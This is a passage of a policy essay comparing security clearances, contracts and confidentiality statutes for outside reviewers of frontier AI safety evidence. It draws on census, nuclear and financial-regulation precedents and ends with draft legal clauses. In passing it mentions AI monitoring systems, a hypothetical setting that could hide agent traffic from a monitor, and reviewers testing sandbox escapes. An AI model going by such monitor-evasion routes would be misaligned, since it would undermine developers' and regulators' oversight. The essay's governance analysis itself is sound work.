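In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers without restricting what they could do with the files, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Somebody presumably uploaded the files on purpose, though Hurel and colleagues use the leak as an example of accidental exposure. Vetting might therefore have helped a little, but keeping the files on Meta's own computers would have helped much more.

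### How much vetting reviewers could remove

A simple sum shows how much of the insider risk comes from reviewers. For each group of people with access, multiply the number of people by the chance that one of them leaks in a year, then add up the groups:

Expected leaks per year = (staff × yearly rate for staff) + (reviewers × yearly rate for reviewers)

Suppose a developer has 1,000 staff and 10 outside reviewers, and each person has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking each year. On average, the staff would cause 1 leak a year and the reviewers 0.01, for a total of 1.01. Vetting that stopped every leak by a reviewer would reduce the total to 1, a cut of about 1%. The percentage would be the same for any leak rate, as long as both groups shared it.

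Vetting is far from perfect, so the last column of the next table assumes that it stops half of the reviewers' leaks, which is probably an overestimate.

| Change to the assumptions | Cut in insider leaks if vetting is perfect | Cut if vetting stops half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.5% |
| Reviewers have access for only six weeks a year | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Reviewers are ten times as likely to leak as staff | 9% | 5% |
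| There are 200 reviewers | 17% | 8% |
| Only 40 of the staff can see the evidence | 20% | 10% |
| Only 40 staff can see it, and reviewers are ten times as likely to leak | 71% | 36% |

How much vetting reviewers lowers the total risk of a leak depends heavily on how many staff already have access. If the whole company can read an incident report, vetting ten outsiders barely lowers the risk. If only 40 engineers know the rules of the company's monitoring system, ten reviewers increase that number by a quarter, so it is reasonable to vet them.

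Nobody has measured whether reviewers leak more often than staff. Reviewers might, because they own no shares in the company and may feel a duty to warn the public. But a reviewer's career depends on a reputation for discretion, and the developer can watch ten visitors more closely than 1,000 employees. The six-week figure probably understates the risk, since reviewers still remember what they saw once their accounts close.

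The sum also treats all leaks as equally harmful. METR's Frontier Risk Report drew on non-public information from four developers, so a leak by one METR staff member could hurt four companies. If the average leak by a reviewer did five times as much damage as one by an employee, reviewers would account for about 5% of the expected harm in the basic case.

If vetting works, a developer would gain much more by applying it to its own staff than to outside reviewers. Stopping half of the staff's leaks would cut the total by almost 50%, compared with 0.5% for half of the reviewers' leaks. Requiring clearances only from reviewers therefore addresses a small part of the risk. Government clearances would be a poor way to vet staff, though, because the citizenship rule would exclude many of the engineers who built the systems.

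### The file on the reviewer

Clearing a reviewer also creates a file on them that must itself be kept secret. If it leaked, a foreign intelligence service could use the relatives, debts or arrests it lists to choose and approach a target.

Hackers have stolen such files before. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most federal background investigations, discovered that intruders had been copying its records. It concluded that they had taken the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people from its investigation databases. According to Computer Weekly's *Basic security could have prevented OPM breach says report*, 19.7 million of these people had applied for an investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were applicants' spouses or partners.

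Krebs on Security (2016), drawing on a congressional investigation, reports that OPM tried to expel hackers from its network in the spring of 2014 but missed one. In June that intruder installed malware on a server belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks, and in July and August copied the background investigation files. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) adds that in December the hackers took 4.2 million personnel records from a connected data centre at the Interior Department. They took 5.6 million people's fingerprints the following March, less than a month before OPM detected the intrusion.

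OPM's director told Congress that the intruders got into the network with a KeyPoint user's login. So the government lost its vetting files through stolen credentials, which vetting does not prevent. The Intercept's *OPM spent less than nearly all other federal agencies on cybersecurity* (2016) quotes a former senior NSA official calling the data "crown-jewels material".

Congress later required OPM to offer the victims ten years of identity protection instead of three, as the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) records. This helps against fraud, but it does nothing for someone whose brother in Shanghai is now known to a foreign intelligence service, and it cannot replace stolen fingerprints.

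The breach does not show how safe the files are now, because DCSA has since taken over the investigations and the government has had more than a decade to improve its defences. But a reviewer who works under an ordinary contract never has to fill in the questionnaire, so there is no such file to steal.

A pool of 32 cleared reviewers would also give an intelligence recruiter a short list of targets, whereas the few people at a developer who understand its safeguards are harder to find. Chinese intelligence approached Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, through LinkedIn in 2017, years after he had left the agency. A reviewer could likewise remain a target long after losing access.

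### The case for the whole clearance system

Defenders of clearances can object that the sum treats a clearance as a background check and nothing more. Someone who reads classified material also works inside a system of rooms, computers and rules, and these do address carelessness and stolen passwords:

- Visitors to rooms accredited for intelligence material hand over their phones and other devices, and cleared staff escort anyone without a clearance.
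- Classified networks are separate from the internet and record what people do on them, so a hacker abroad who steals a password cannot simply log in.
- Criminal penalties give reviewers a stronger reason to be careful than the threat of a lawsuit.
- Cleared contractors must report suspicious approaches, and DCSA can compare reports from thousands of sites. It might recognise that a consultancy offering a reviewer easy money is a front for a foreign service, which a small nonprofit would struggle to discover.

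This is a good argument for secure working conditions, and a foreign government could probably break into a small evaluator's office more easily than into the NSA's. But if a cleared reviewer reads OpenAI's unclassified transcripts on an OpenAI laptop, the government does not supply the room or the network, and those criminal penalties do not apply.

Developers can provide most of the protection against leaks themselves, through measures that work without an American security clearance. Brundage and colleagues recommend monitored company devices, work on the developer's premises, and dividing an audit so that no single auditor sees everything. Charnock and colleagues find similar arrangements in other fields. In American patent lawsuits, experts can inspect a rival company's source code on a secured computer, under rules that require each inspection to be logged and forbid taking copies away.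 European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices at the bank they are examining and have read-only access to its systems.

Newer technology may eventually let reviewers test a model without being able to copy it. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK's AISI that used secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer chip. The enclaves protected both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. So far the trials have covered only small systems that are not in commercial use.

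Counter-intelligence support is the hardest part of the clearance system to copy. The FBI warns companies without clearances about foreign spies, but it cannot freely share the classified details with them. An evaluator that foreign spies regularly approached might benefit from one cleared security officer, who could receive those details while the reviewers worked under contract.

### Whether developers share more with cleared people

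A clearance might be worthwhile even if it barely reduced leaks, provided it persuaded developers to show reviewers more evidence. A company's lawyers may more readily approve access for someone the government has investigated than for a stranger from a nonprofit.

The best evidence for this is what government testers can already access, such as the models with reduced safeguards that CAISI receives and the internal security information that Anthropic has shared. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests.

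But NIST does not attribute this access to clearances, and there are other possible reasons for it. CAISI can offer expertise that the company lacks, and it belongs to a department that can restrict the company's exports. Reviewers who apparently needed no clearance get similar material. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual refusals, and Charnock and colleagues cite similar access for SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats.

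Vetted government staff can also lose access that private reviewers keep. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers the September interruption to AISI's testing, which had nothing to do with how well AISI vetted its staff. METR was working on its review inside Anthropic that same autumn.

Clearances might not have changed what developers withheld from METR either. OpenAI had also withdrawn the main model involved in the July incident from its own researchers. Anthropic made its November redactions to keep information from competitors, who could have read the published report whether or not its writers had clearances.

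Charnock and colleagues describe the access that Amodei has promised without mentioning a clearance requirement. No developer appears to have said publicly that it would show a cleared reviewer something it refuses to show an uncleared one. A developer could settle the question by listing the evidence it would release to a team under contract and what it would add if the same people had clearances.

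### When the risk falls, moves or grows

Clearing reviewers lowers the total leak risk when few employees know the secret, the vetting works and nobody makes extra copies. A team of already cleared reviewers who read a closely held safeguard design in the developer's secure room would meet these conditions and avoid the long wait for clearances.

Moving evidence from a reviewer's office to a government site transfers the risk of a leak to the government. Suppose an evaluator stops keeping a developer's agent logs on its own computers and its staff read them at an agency instead. The evaluator can no longer lose the logs, but the agency's staff or hackers in its network could take them. This may be worthwhile if the agency has much better security, but the developer would have to trust that security and might find it harder to check who had opened the files.

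The risk grows when the government's copy is an additional one, and a small added risk is enough to cancel the benefit of vetting. In the basic example, vetting that stopped half of the ten reviewers' leaks would prevent 0.005 leaks a year, or one every 200 years. If ten cleared officials could open the new copy and leaked as rarely as the vetted reviewers, they would cancel that benefit. A one in 200 chance each year that hackers stole the copy from the agency's network would also cancel it. An agency that held evidence from several developers would be a more attractive target, and a single theft could expose evidence from all of them.

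A developer could also increase the risk by trusting clearances too much. For example, it might let cleared reviewers keep their accounts open between visits. It would then lose a reliable protection against stolen credentials and rely instead on the clearance, which protects only weakly against disloyalty.

Sharing more evidence with reviewers also raises the risk of a leak, but it can be worthwhile because reviewers find weaknesses through which other people could leak. In the basic example, the ten reviewers cause 0.01 leaks a year before any vetting. If their work led to fixes that made the 1,000 staff 1% less likely to leak, it would prevent as many leaks as the reviewers caused.

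## Legal duties of confidentiality as an alternative to clearances

Most outside reviewers who see safety evidence today have only a contractual duty to the developer to keep it secret. A law could bind them more firmly, with prison for the worst breaches, without classifying the evidence. Governments already have such laws for outsiders who handle census records, nuclear plants' security plans and banks' internal files.

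### What a contract can and cannot do

A developer can use a contract to control nearly everything a reviewer does with its evidence. Charnock and colleagues list terms that would let a developer forbid off-site copies, screen material before it leaves the building and have lawyers check the reviewers' notes. Amodei has proposed letting Anthropic redact only information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party.

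Reviewers can also ask for a safe harbour clause, in which the developer promises not to sue them for good-faith testing within agreed limits. Without one, a reviewer who broke out of a sandbox to prove that it was weak might worry that the company would treat the test as hacking.

The developer can also vet reviewers itself by confirming their identity and past jobs, searching court records and asking about conflicts of interest. The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any. But a company cannot search FBI or intelligence files, and it can use security as a pretext for rejecting a likely critic.

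The threat of a lawsuit is limited by how much the defendant can pay. Suppose a leak costs a developer $500 million and the reviewer works for a nonprofit with $10 million in total assets. Even if a court awarded full damages, the developer could collect only 2% of them from the nonprofit. Reviewers probably fear losing their reputation and future access more than they fear the damages.

A contract also binds only the people who sign it, so it does not bind a journalist who receives a leaked transcript. It cannot override a court order to hand over documents. At most, it can require the reviewer to warn the developer and ask the judge for a protective order limiting who may read the documents.

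The greatest weakness of a confidentiality agreement is that it needs the developer's consent. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned companies to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that refuse. They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the release of findings and disclose only that a review took place. Even without such a clause, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of reviews, according to Brundage and colleagues.

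### Sworn researchers at the Census Bureau

The US Census Bureau lets outside researchers study confidential records of people and businesses after they swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. According to Federal Statistical Research Data Centers' *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), people with this Special Sworn Status face the same penalties as the bureau's own staff for disclosing what they see: up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

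The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* describes the vetting, which includes fingerprints, an online background check and an interview. DCSA does the final part. The bureau's page at one point calls the resulting status a security clearance, but the status gives no access to classified information. Foreign nationals can apply if they are affiliated with a US institution and have lived in the US for 36 of the past 60 months. An Indian researcher who has spent the past decade in California could meet the residence rule now instead of waiting years for citizenship.

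The bureau can take 12 weeks to review a project. Vetting starts only after the bureau approves it, and applicants should allow at least three to four months for that step. The total of six or seven months is about the same as the average wait for a Secret clearance, so an AI law that copied the whole procedure would open safety reviews to more people without speeding them up much.

New researchers work in secure laboratories, most of them on university campuses or in Federal Reserve Banks. They use terminals without hard drives, and the data stay on the bureau's servers. They cannot use phones or the internet. Every result needs a disclosure review before it leaves the laboratory, which usually takes about six weeks, and even a description of the findings in words may need one.

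The bureau's data rules would make an AI review unworkable. Researchers may never publish information about a particular business or use the data for regulation or enforcement, but an AI reviewer has to name the developer and explain what is wrong with its safeguards. The bureau also chooses whom to swear in and accepts only projects that benefit its own programmes, so a researcher has no more right to this status than to a clearance.

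The federal statistical-confidentiality law, in the U.S. Code's *Confidential Information Protection*, lets a statistical agency make outsiders its "agents" by contract. An agent who has sworn to follow the rules and then knowingly and wilfully discloses protected information faces up to five years in prison or a fine of up to $250,000. A similar AI law could require an oath from reviewers and attach criminal penalties to their contracts without changing the legal status of the evidence.

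### Unclassified secrets at nuclear plants

Nuclear security plans resemble AI safeguard designs more closely than census records do. The U.S. Code's *Safeguards information* requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to prevent unauthorised disclosure of detailed security information about the companies it regulates. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* covers details such as alarm layouts, passwords and guards' arrival times, as well as safety analyses if a leak could make theft or sabotage significantly more likely. This information is unclassified, and the government does not have to own it. The ownership rule that stops officials from classifying a developer's monitoring system would therefore not block a similar law.

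Anyone who wants access needs a need-to-know, an FBI fingerprint check of criminal records, and a background check or other approved evidence that they are trustworthy and reliable. The company does much of the vetting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Blue Energy, Inc* (2026) ordered a company planning a reactor to nominate one "reviewing official". Once approved by the commission, the official decides who else gets access and must give anyone they refuse the documented reasons. Anyone seeking access has at least 10 days to start correcting an error in the FBI's records.

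The order lets Blue Energy share the information with foreign nationals if it carries out extra checks and the commission approves them in writing. The checks must include an equivalent criminal records check, which a foreign government can supply, and a closer look at employment and credit history. Someone with an active US clearance has already met the fingerprint requirement.

An AI law could not leave these decisions to the developer, because it would then choose its own reviewers. The nuclear rules have a better way to settle disputes. When a participant in a commission hearing asks for protected information, the organisation that produced it, or the commission's staff if they also hold it, first decides whether the participant needs it. If the two sides disagree, the officer presiding over the hearing decides. A similar official could decide whether METR needed a log that a developer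 wanted to withhold.

The rules on publication are also useful. The parts of an inspection report that reveal an uncorrected weakness stay secret, but the commission can release them once the company fixes it, if disclosure would not endanger similar plants. Under such a rule, a reviewer who found that one setting could hide agent traffic from a monitor would keep the method secret at first and could probably publish it after the fix.

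The U.S. Code's *Violation of sections* sets a penalty for wilful violations of up to two years in prison, a $5,000 fine, or both, and a heavier one for anyone who intended to injure the United States. In June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed changing its security requirements, including those for handling this information, to give companies more flexibility.

Copying this model would be risky because it gives officials power over information that private companies own. If an AI law used a phrase as broad as "security-related information", a regulator could stop a developer from publishing its own safety research, or mark an embarrassing review as protected. To prevent this, the law would need a short list of protected items.

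### Skilled persons in British finance

British financial regulators can order a review that a company does not want. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority can require a bank to commission a report from a "skilled person", often an accounting or consulting firm. Either regulator can also appoint the skilled person itself. The bank pays in both cases, and its suppliers must give any help the skilled person reasonably needs.

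The act requires no security vetting. The regulator must be satisfied that the skilled person has the right skills, and in practice it also asks about conflicts of interest. Disclosing confidential information from the review without permission is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

This model is the only one of the four designed to check a particular company's conduct, and it would fit a review of whether a developer followed its own safety policy. But it is poorly suited to publishing findings, because the report normally goes only to the regulator and the bank. In 2014 the FCA had the consultancy Promontory examine how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The FCA published a summary in 2016 but said it could not release the full report without the bank's consent. Someone leaked the report to the BBC in 2017, and a parliamentary committee published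 it in 2018.

The criminal penalty did not prevent that leak. Until then, the duty of confidentiality had kept a matter of obvious public interest from the bank's customers. An AI law that copied British financial regulators' power to order reviews would need different rules on publication.

### The gap in the US Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, and the offender also loses their job. The act has no vetting rules of its own. A government tester who wants to publish confidential details needs a law or regulation that permits it.

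The Trade Secrets Act covers few people outside the government. If CAISI hired a METR researcher as a special government employee for two months, the act would apply to them. If CAISI paid METR to do the same work as a contractor, it generally would not. Congress has closed this gap in some fields. For example, the Toxic Substances Control Act treats government contractors who receive chemical companies' secrets as federal employees under its criminal penalty. Congress could do the same for AI reviewers by adding one sentence to an AI law.

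The Trade Secrets Act is separate from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes it a crime for anyone to steal trade secrets. Under the 1996 law, a reviewer who sold a developer's training methods to a rival could get up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if they meant to benefit a foreign government. When no foreign government is involved, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically. The 1996 law would therefore probably not cover a reviewer who gave documents to a newspaper out of conscience.

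### What AI laws already provide

The EU has gone furthest towards binding reviewers by law. Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only what they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Independent experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model have the same duty. If a developer refuses them access, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

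Article 78 of the EU AI Act contains no criminal penalty, so any punishment for a reviewer who breaches confidentiality depends on national law and the terms of their appointment. The article makes an exception for disclosures that EU trade-secret law permits, including those that reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. A reviewer could use this exception as a defence, but it might not cover disclosing that a model is dangerous if no wrongdoing was involved.

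Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. They also promise to run background checks on staff and contractors who could access unreleased weights. These checks are private and do not require a government clearance. For some outside evaluators, the developers promise not to retaliate against them for publishing, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days.

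American state laws mostly regulate what developers disclose. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it gives those third parties no right to see information. Every three months, developers normally send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI. They may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The law's whistleblower protections cover certain employees, but not reviewers from independent nonprofits.

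New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither state vets outside reviewers or gives them a duty of confidentiality. Illinois's SB 315 goes further with an annual audit, but its audit clause does not specify whom the auditor may interview or which logs they may see.

Two federal bills introduced in 2025 would fill parts of the gap. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit advanced systems to an Energy Department testing programme that would include classified tests. Outsiders could then need clearances to see some of the results. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect independent contractors as well as employees, so it might cover some reviewers. Either bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by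 early January 2027.

### Clauses for an AI review law

A law that combined the useful parts of these models could be fairly short. It might contain clauses like these:

- An independent regulator accredits reviewers and assigns them to large developers. The developer must show them whatever its own risk team can see, or give written reasons for refusing within five working days.
- Reviewers of any nationality can qualify. The regulator checks their identity, criminal record and conflicts of interest within 30 days, and must give reasons if it refuses them.
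- A reviewer who wilfully discloses model weights, unfixed security weaknesses, listed trade secrets or users' personal data commits a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years.
- Nobody may punish a reviewer for reporting a serious danger in confidence to the regulator or another named public body, even if the developer has broken no law.
- The developer has 15 working days to request redactions, and may request them only for the items listed in the law. The reviewer states whether each redaction affects the conclusions.
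- An official independent of both sides settles disputes about access and redaction within 10 working days.
- The regulator may remove a reviewer only for a documented breach or conflict of interest, and must announce that it has done so.

A contract cannot give outside experts access if the developer refuses to sign it. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. Those inspectors are government employees, but a law can also force a company to admit private experts, as British law does with the "skilled persons" who review financial firms.

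The clause on reporting danger would go beyond the protection in current American law. Under a 2016 trade-secrets law, a person may disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A reviewer who found that a model could help build a virus might have no violation to report. Developers would object that anyone could call a disagreement a danger. But because the report would have to stay confidential, a mistaken one would require the developer to explain itself to the regulator without making its secrets public.

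The limit on redaction works because the list of protected items does not include conclusions. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) discusses phased disclosure as another way to balance openness and secrecy. In AI reviews, this could mean publishing the verdict immediately and the details of a weakness after the developer has fixed it. The law should also set a deadline for publishing the details, perhaps 90 days after the verdict, because otherwise a developer could keep a weakness secret by never fixing it. The disputes official could extend the deadline if publication would endanger the public.

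The law should punish reviewers who leak confidential information, but not the people who receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* notes that actions against recipients, who are often journalists, raise special questions about freedom of speech and the press. A law that punished recipients could face years of litigation.

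Prison would also be the wrong response to most breaches. A reviewer who took notes home by mistake should lose access temporarily rather than face trial. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an organisation's accreditation. Losing accreditation would threaten an evaluator's income much sooner than a criminal case could.

Good clauses would achieve little without people to enforce them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found more gaps in companies' security where a system had weak leadership, requirements, checks or penalties. An AI regulator with only five staff could not settle disputes in 10 days, even if it had extensive powers.

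### Contract, statute and clearance compared

The statute column in this table draws on the existing models as well as the clauses suggested above.

| | Contract | Statute | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | As little as a day once both sides agree | Three to four months' vetting at the Census Bureau; perhaps 30 days with a simpler check | 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret, on average, in industry |
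| Foreign nationals | Yes, if the developer agrees and export rules allow it | Yes, with a residence rule at the Census Bureau and extra checks at nuclear companies | Normally US citizens only |
| Penalty | Damages and loss of future access | Up to five years for census data, or two for nuclear security plans and British bank reviews | Up to 10 years for each offence under the Espionage Act |
| Freedom to publish | Whatever the developer accepts, which may include a full veto | Very little under the British model; the law could instead protect conclusions | The agency can delete classified information, and some duties to submit drafts last for life |
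| Who can end access | The developer | The regulator, with reasons and an appeal if the law provides them | The agency or the president, with little court review |
| Classified material | No | No | Yes, with a need-to-know |

The main advantage of a statute is that lawmakers can choose its terms, but this is also a risk. They could copy the Census Bureau's timetable and the British rules on publication and produce something worse than today's contracts.

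### Penalties after the leak and reviewers abroad

A criminal penalty cannot undo the harm once a reviewer has copied a model's weights to a foreign server. Defenders of clearances can raise this as an objection to confidentiality statutes, but it applies equally to the Espionage Act. Locked-down devices and controlled rooms stop copying, and a statute can require them before anyone sees the evidence, as the Census Bureau does for its own data. Logging also makes the penalty a stronger deterrent, because people are more likely to obey a law if they expect to be caught breaking it.

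A clearance investigation can do more to prevent a leak than a criminal records check, which would probably miss secret payments from a foreign government. The difference matters most for the few items that a foreign intelligence service would spend years trying to steal, and much less for staff interviews or incident reports.

Enforcing these duties abroad is a harder problem. A reviewer could return to a country that will not extradite them and where a judgment for damages might be worthless. The Census Bureau limits this risk by requiring researchers to stay in the United States during the project, and it suspends anyone who works abroad for three months or more. This protects the data, but researchers could still leave afterward and disclose what they remember. Clearances do not solve the problem either. Edward Snowden held one, and he settled in Russia after leaking classified documents.

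If allied countries had similar laws against leaking safety evidence, they could more easily extradite a reviewer who broke them, but the laws would not help if the reviewer moved to China. Extradition between the US and the UK generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, with a possible sentence of at least a year. If only the US made such leaks a crime, a British reviewer who went home might be safe from extradition.

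The threat of prison could also discourage honest people from becoming reviewers. A university researcher might decline if one careless remark in a lecture could lead to a trial. Limiting the crime to wilful disclosure of listed items would remove most of this fear. Reviewers who are unsure whether they can say something should also be able to ask the regulator and rely on its answer.

### Combining the three

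A developer and a regulator can use different methods for different reviewers within the same review. Suppose ten people examine a developer's claim that its model could not help hackers. All ten sign a contract covering devices, notes and working hours, and a statute protects their access and punishes wilful leaks. Three pass a fingerprint and background check to read about unfixed weaknesses in the safeguards. One, who already has a clearance, compares the developer's results with the NSA's.

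This would greatly reduce the effect of the citizenship rule. If 55% of qualified evaluators are citizens, as assumed earlier, a team of ten picked for skill alone has about a one in 400 chance of being all citizens, but it is almost certain to include at least one. That person would still need a sponsor and a clearance, but the other nine could finish most of the review if the clearance never came.

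The government could offer some of its vetting without the rest of the clearance system. Mitch and colleagues consider giving AI developers more access to government personnel vetting programmes as one of several voluntary options. This option is meant for developers' own security, but an AI law could extend the service to outside reviewers who work with the most sensitive safeguards. The government would search its files for signs of foreign recruitment and report any concern to the regulator, which would make the decision. Reviewers would not need to be citizens or have a classified job, though a search would reveal less about someone who had recently arrived in the country.

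Over time, more material would tend to end up in the stricter categories. A developer's lawyers have little reason to label a document open when they could restrict it, and an agency that helped to write one paragraph might try to classify the whole file. To discourage this, the regulator could publish the number of items in each category and let reviewers challenge any label. Congress could then question a sharp rise in the share of items requiring a clearance, such as from 2% to 20% in a year.
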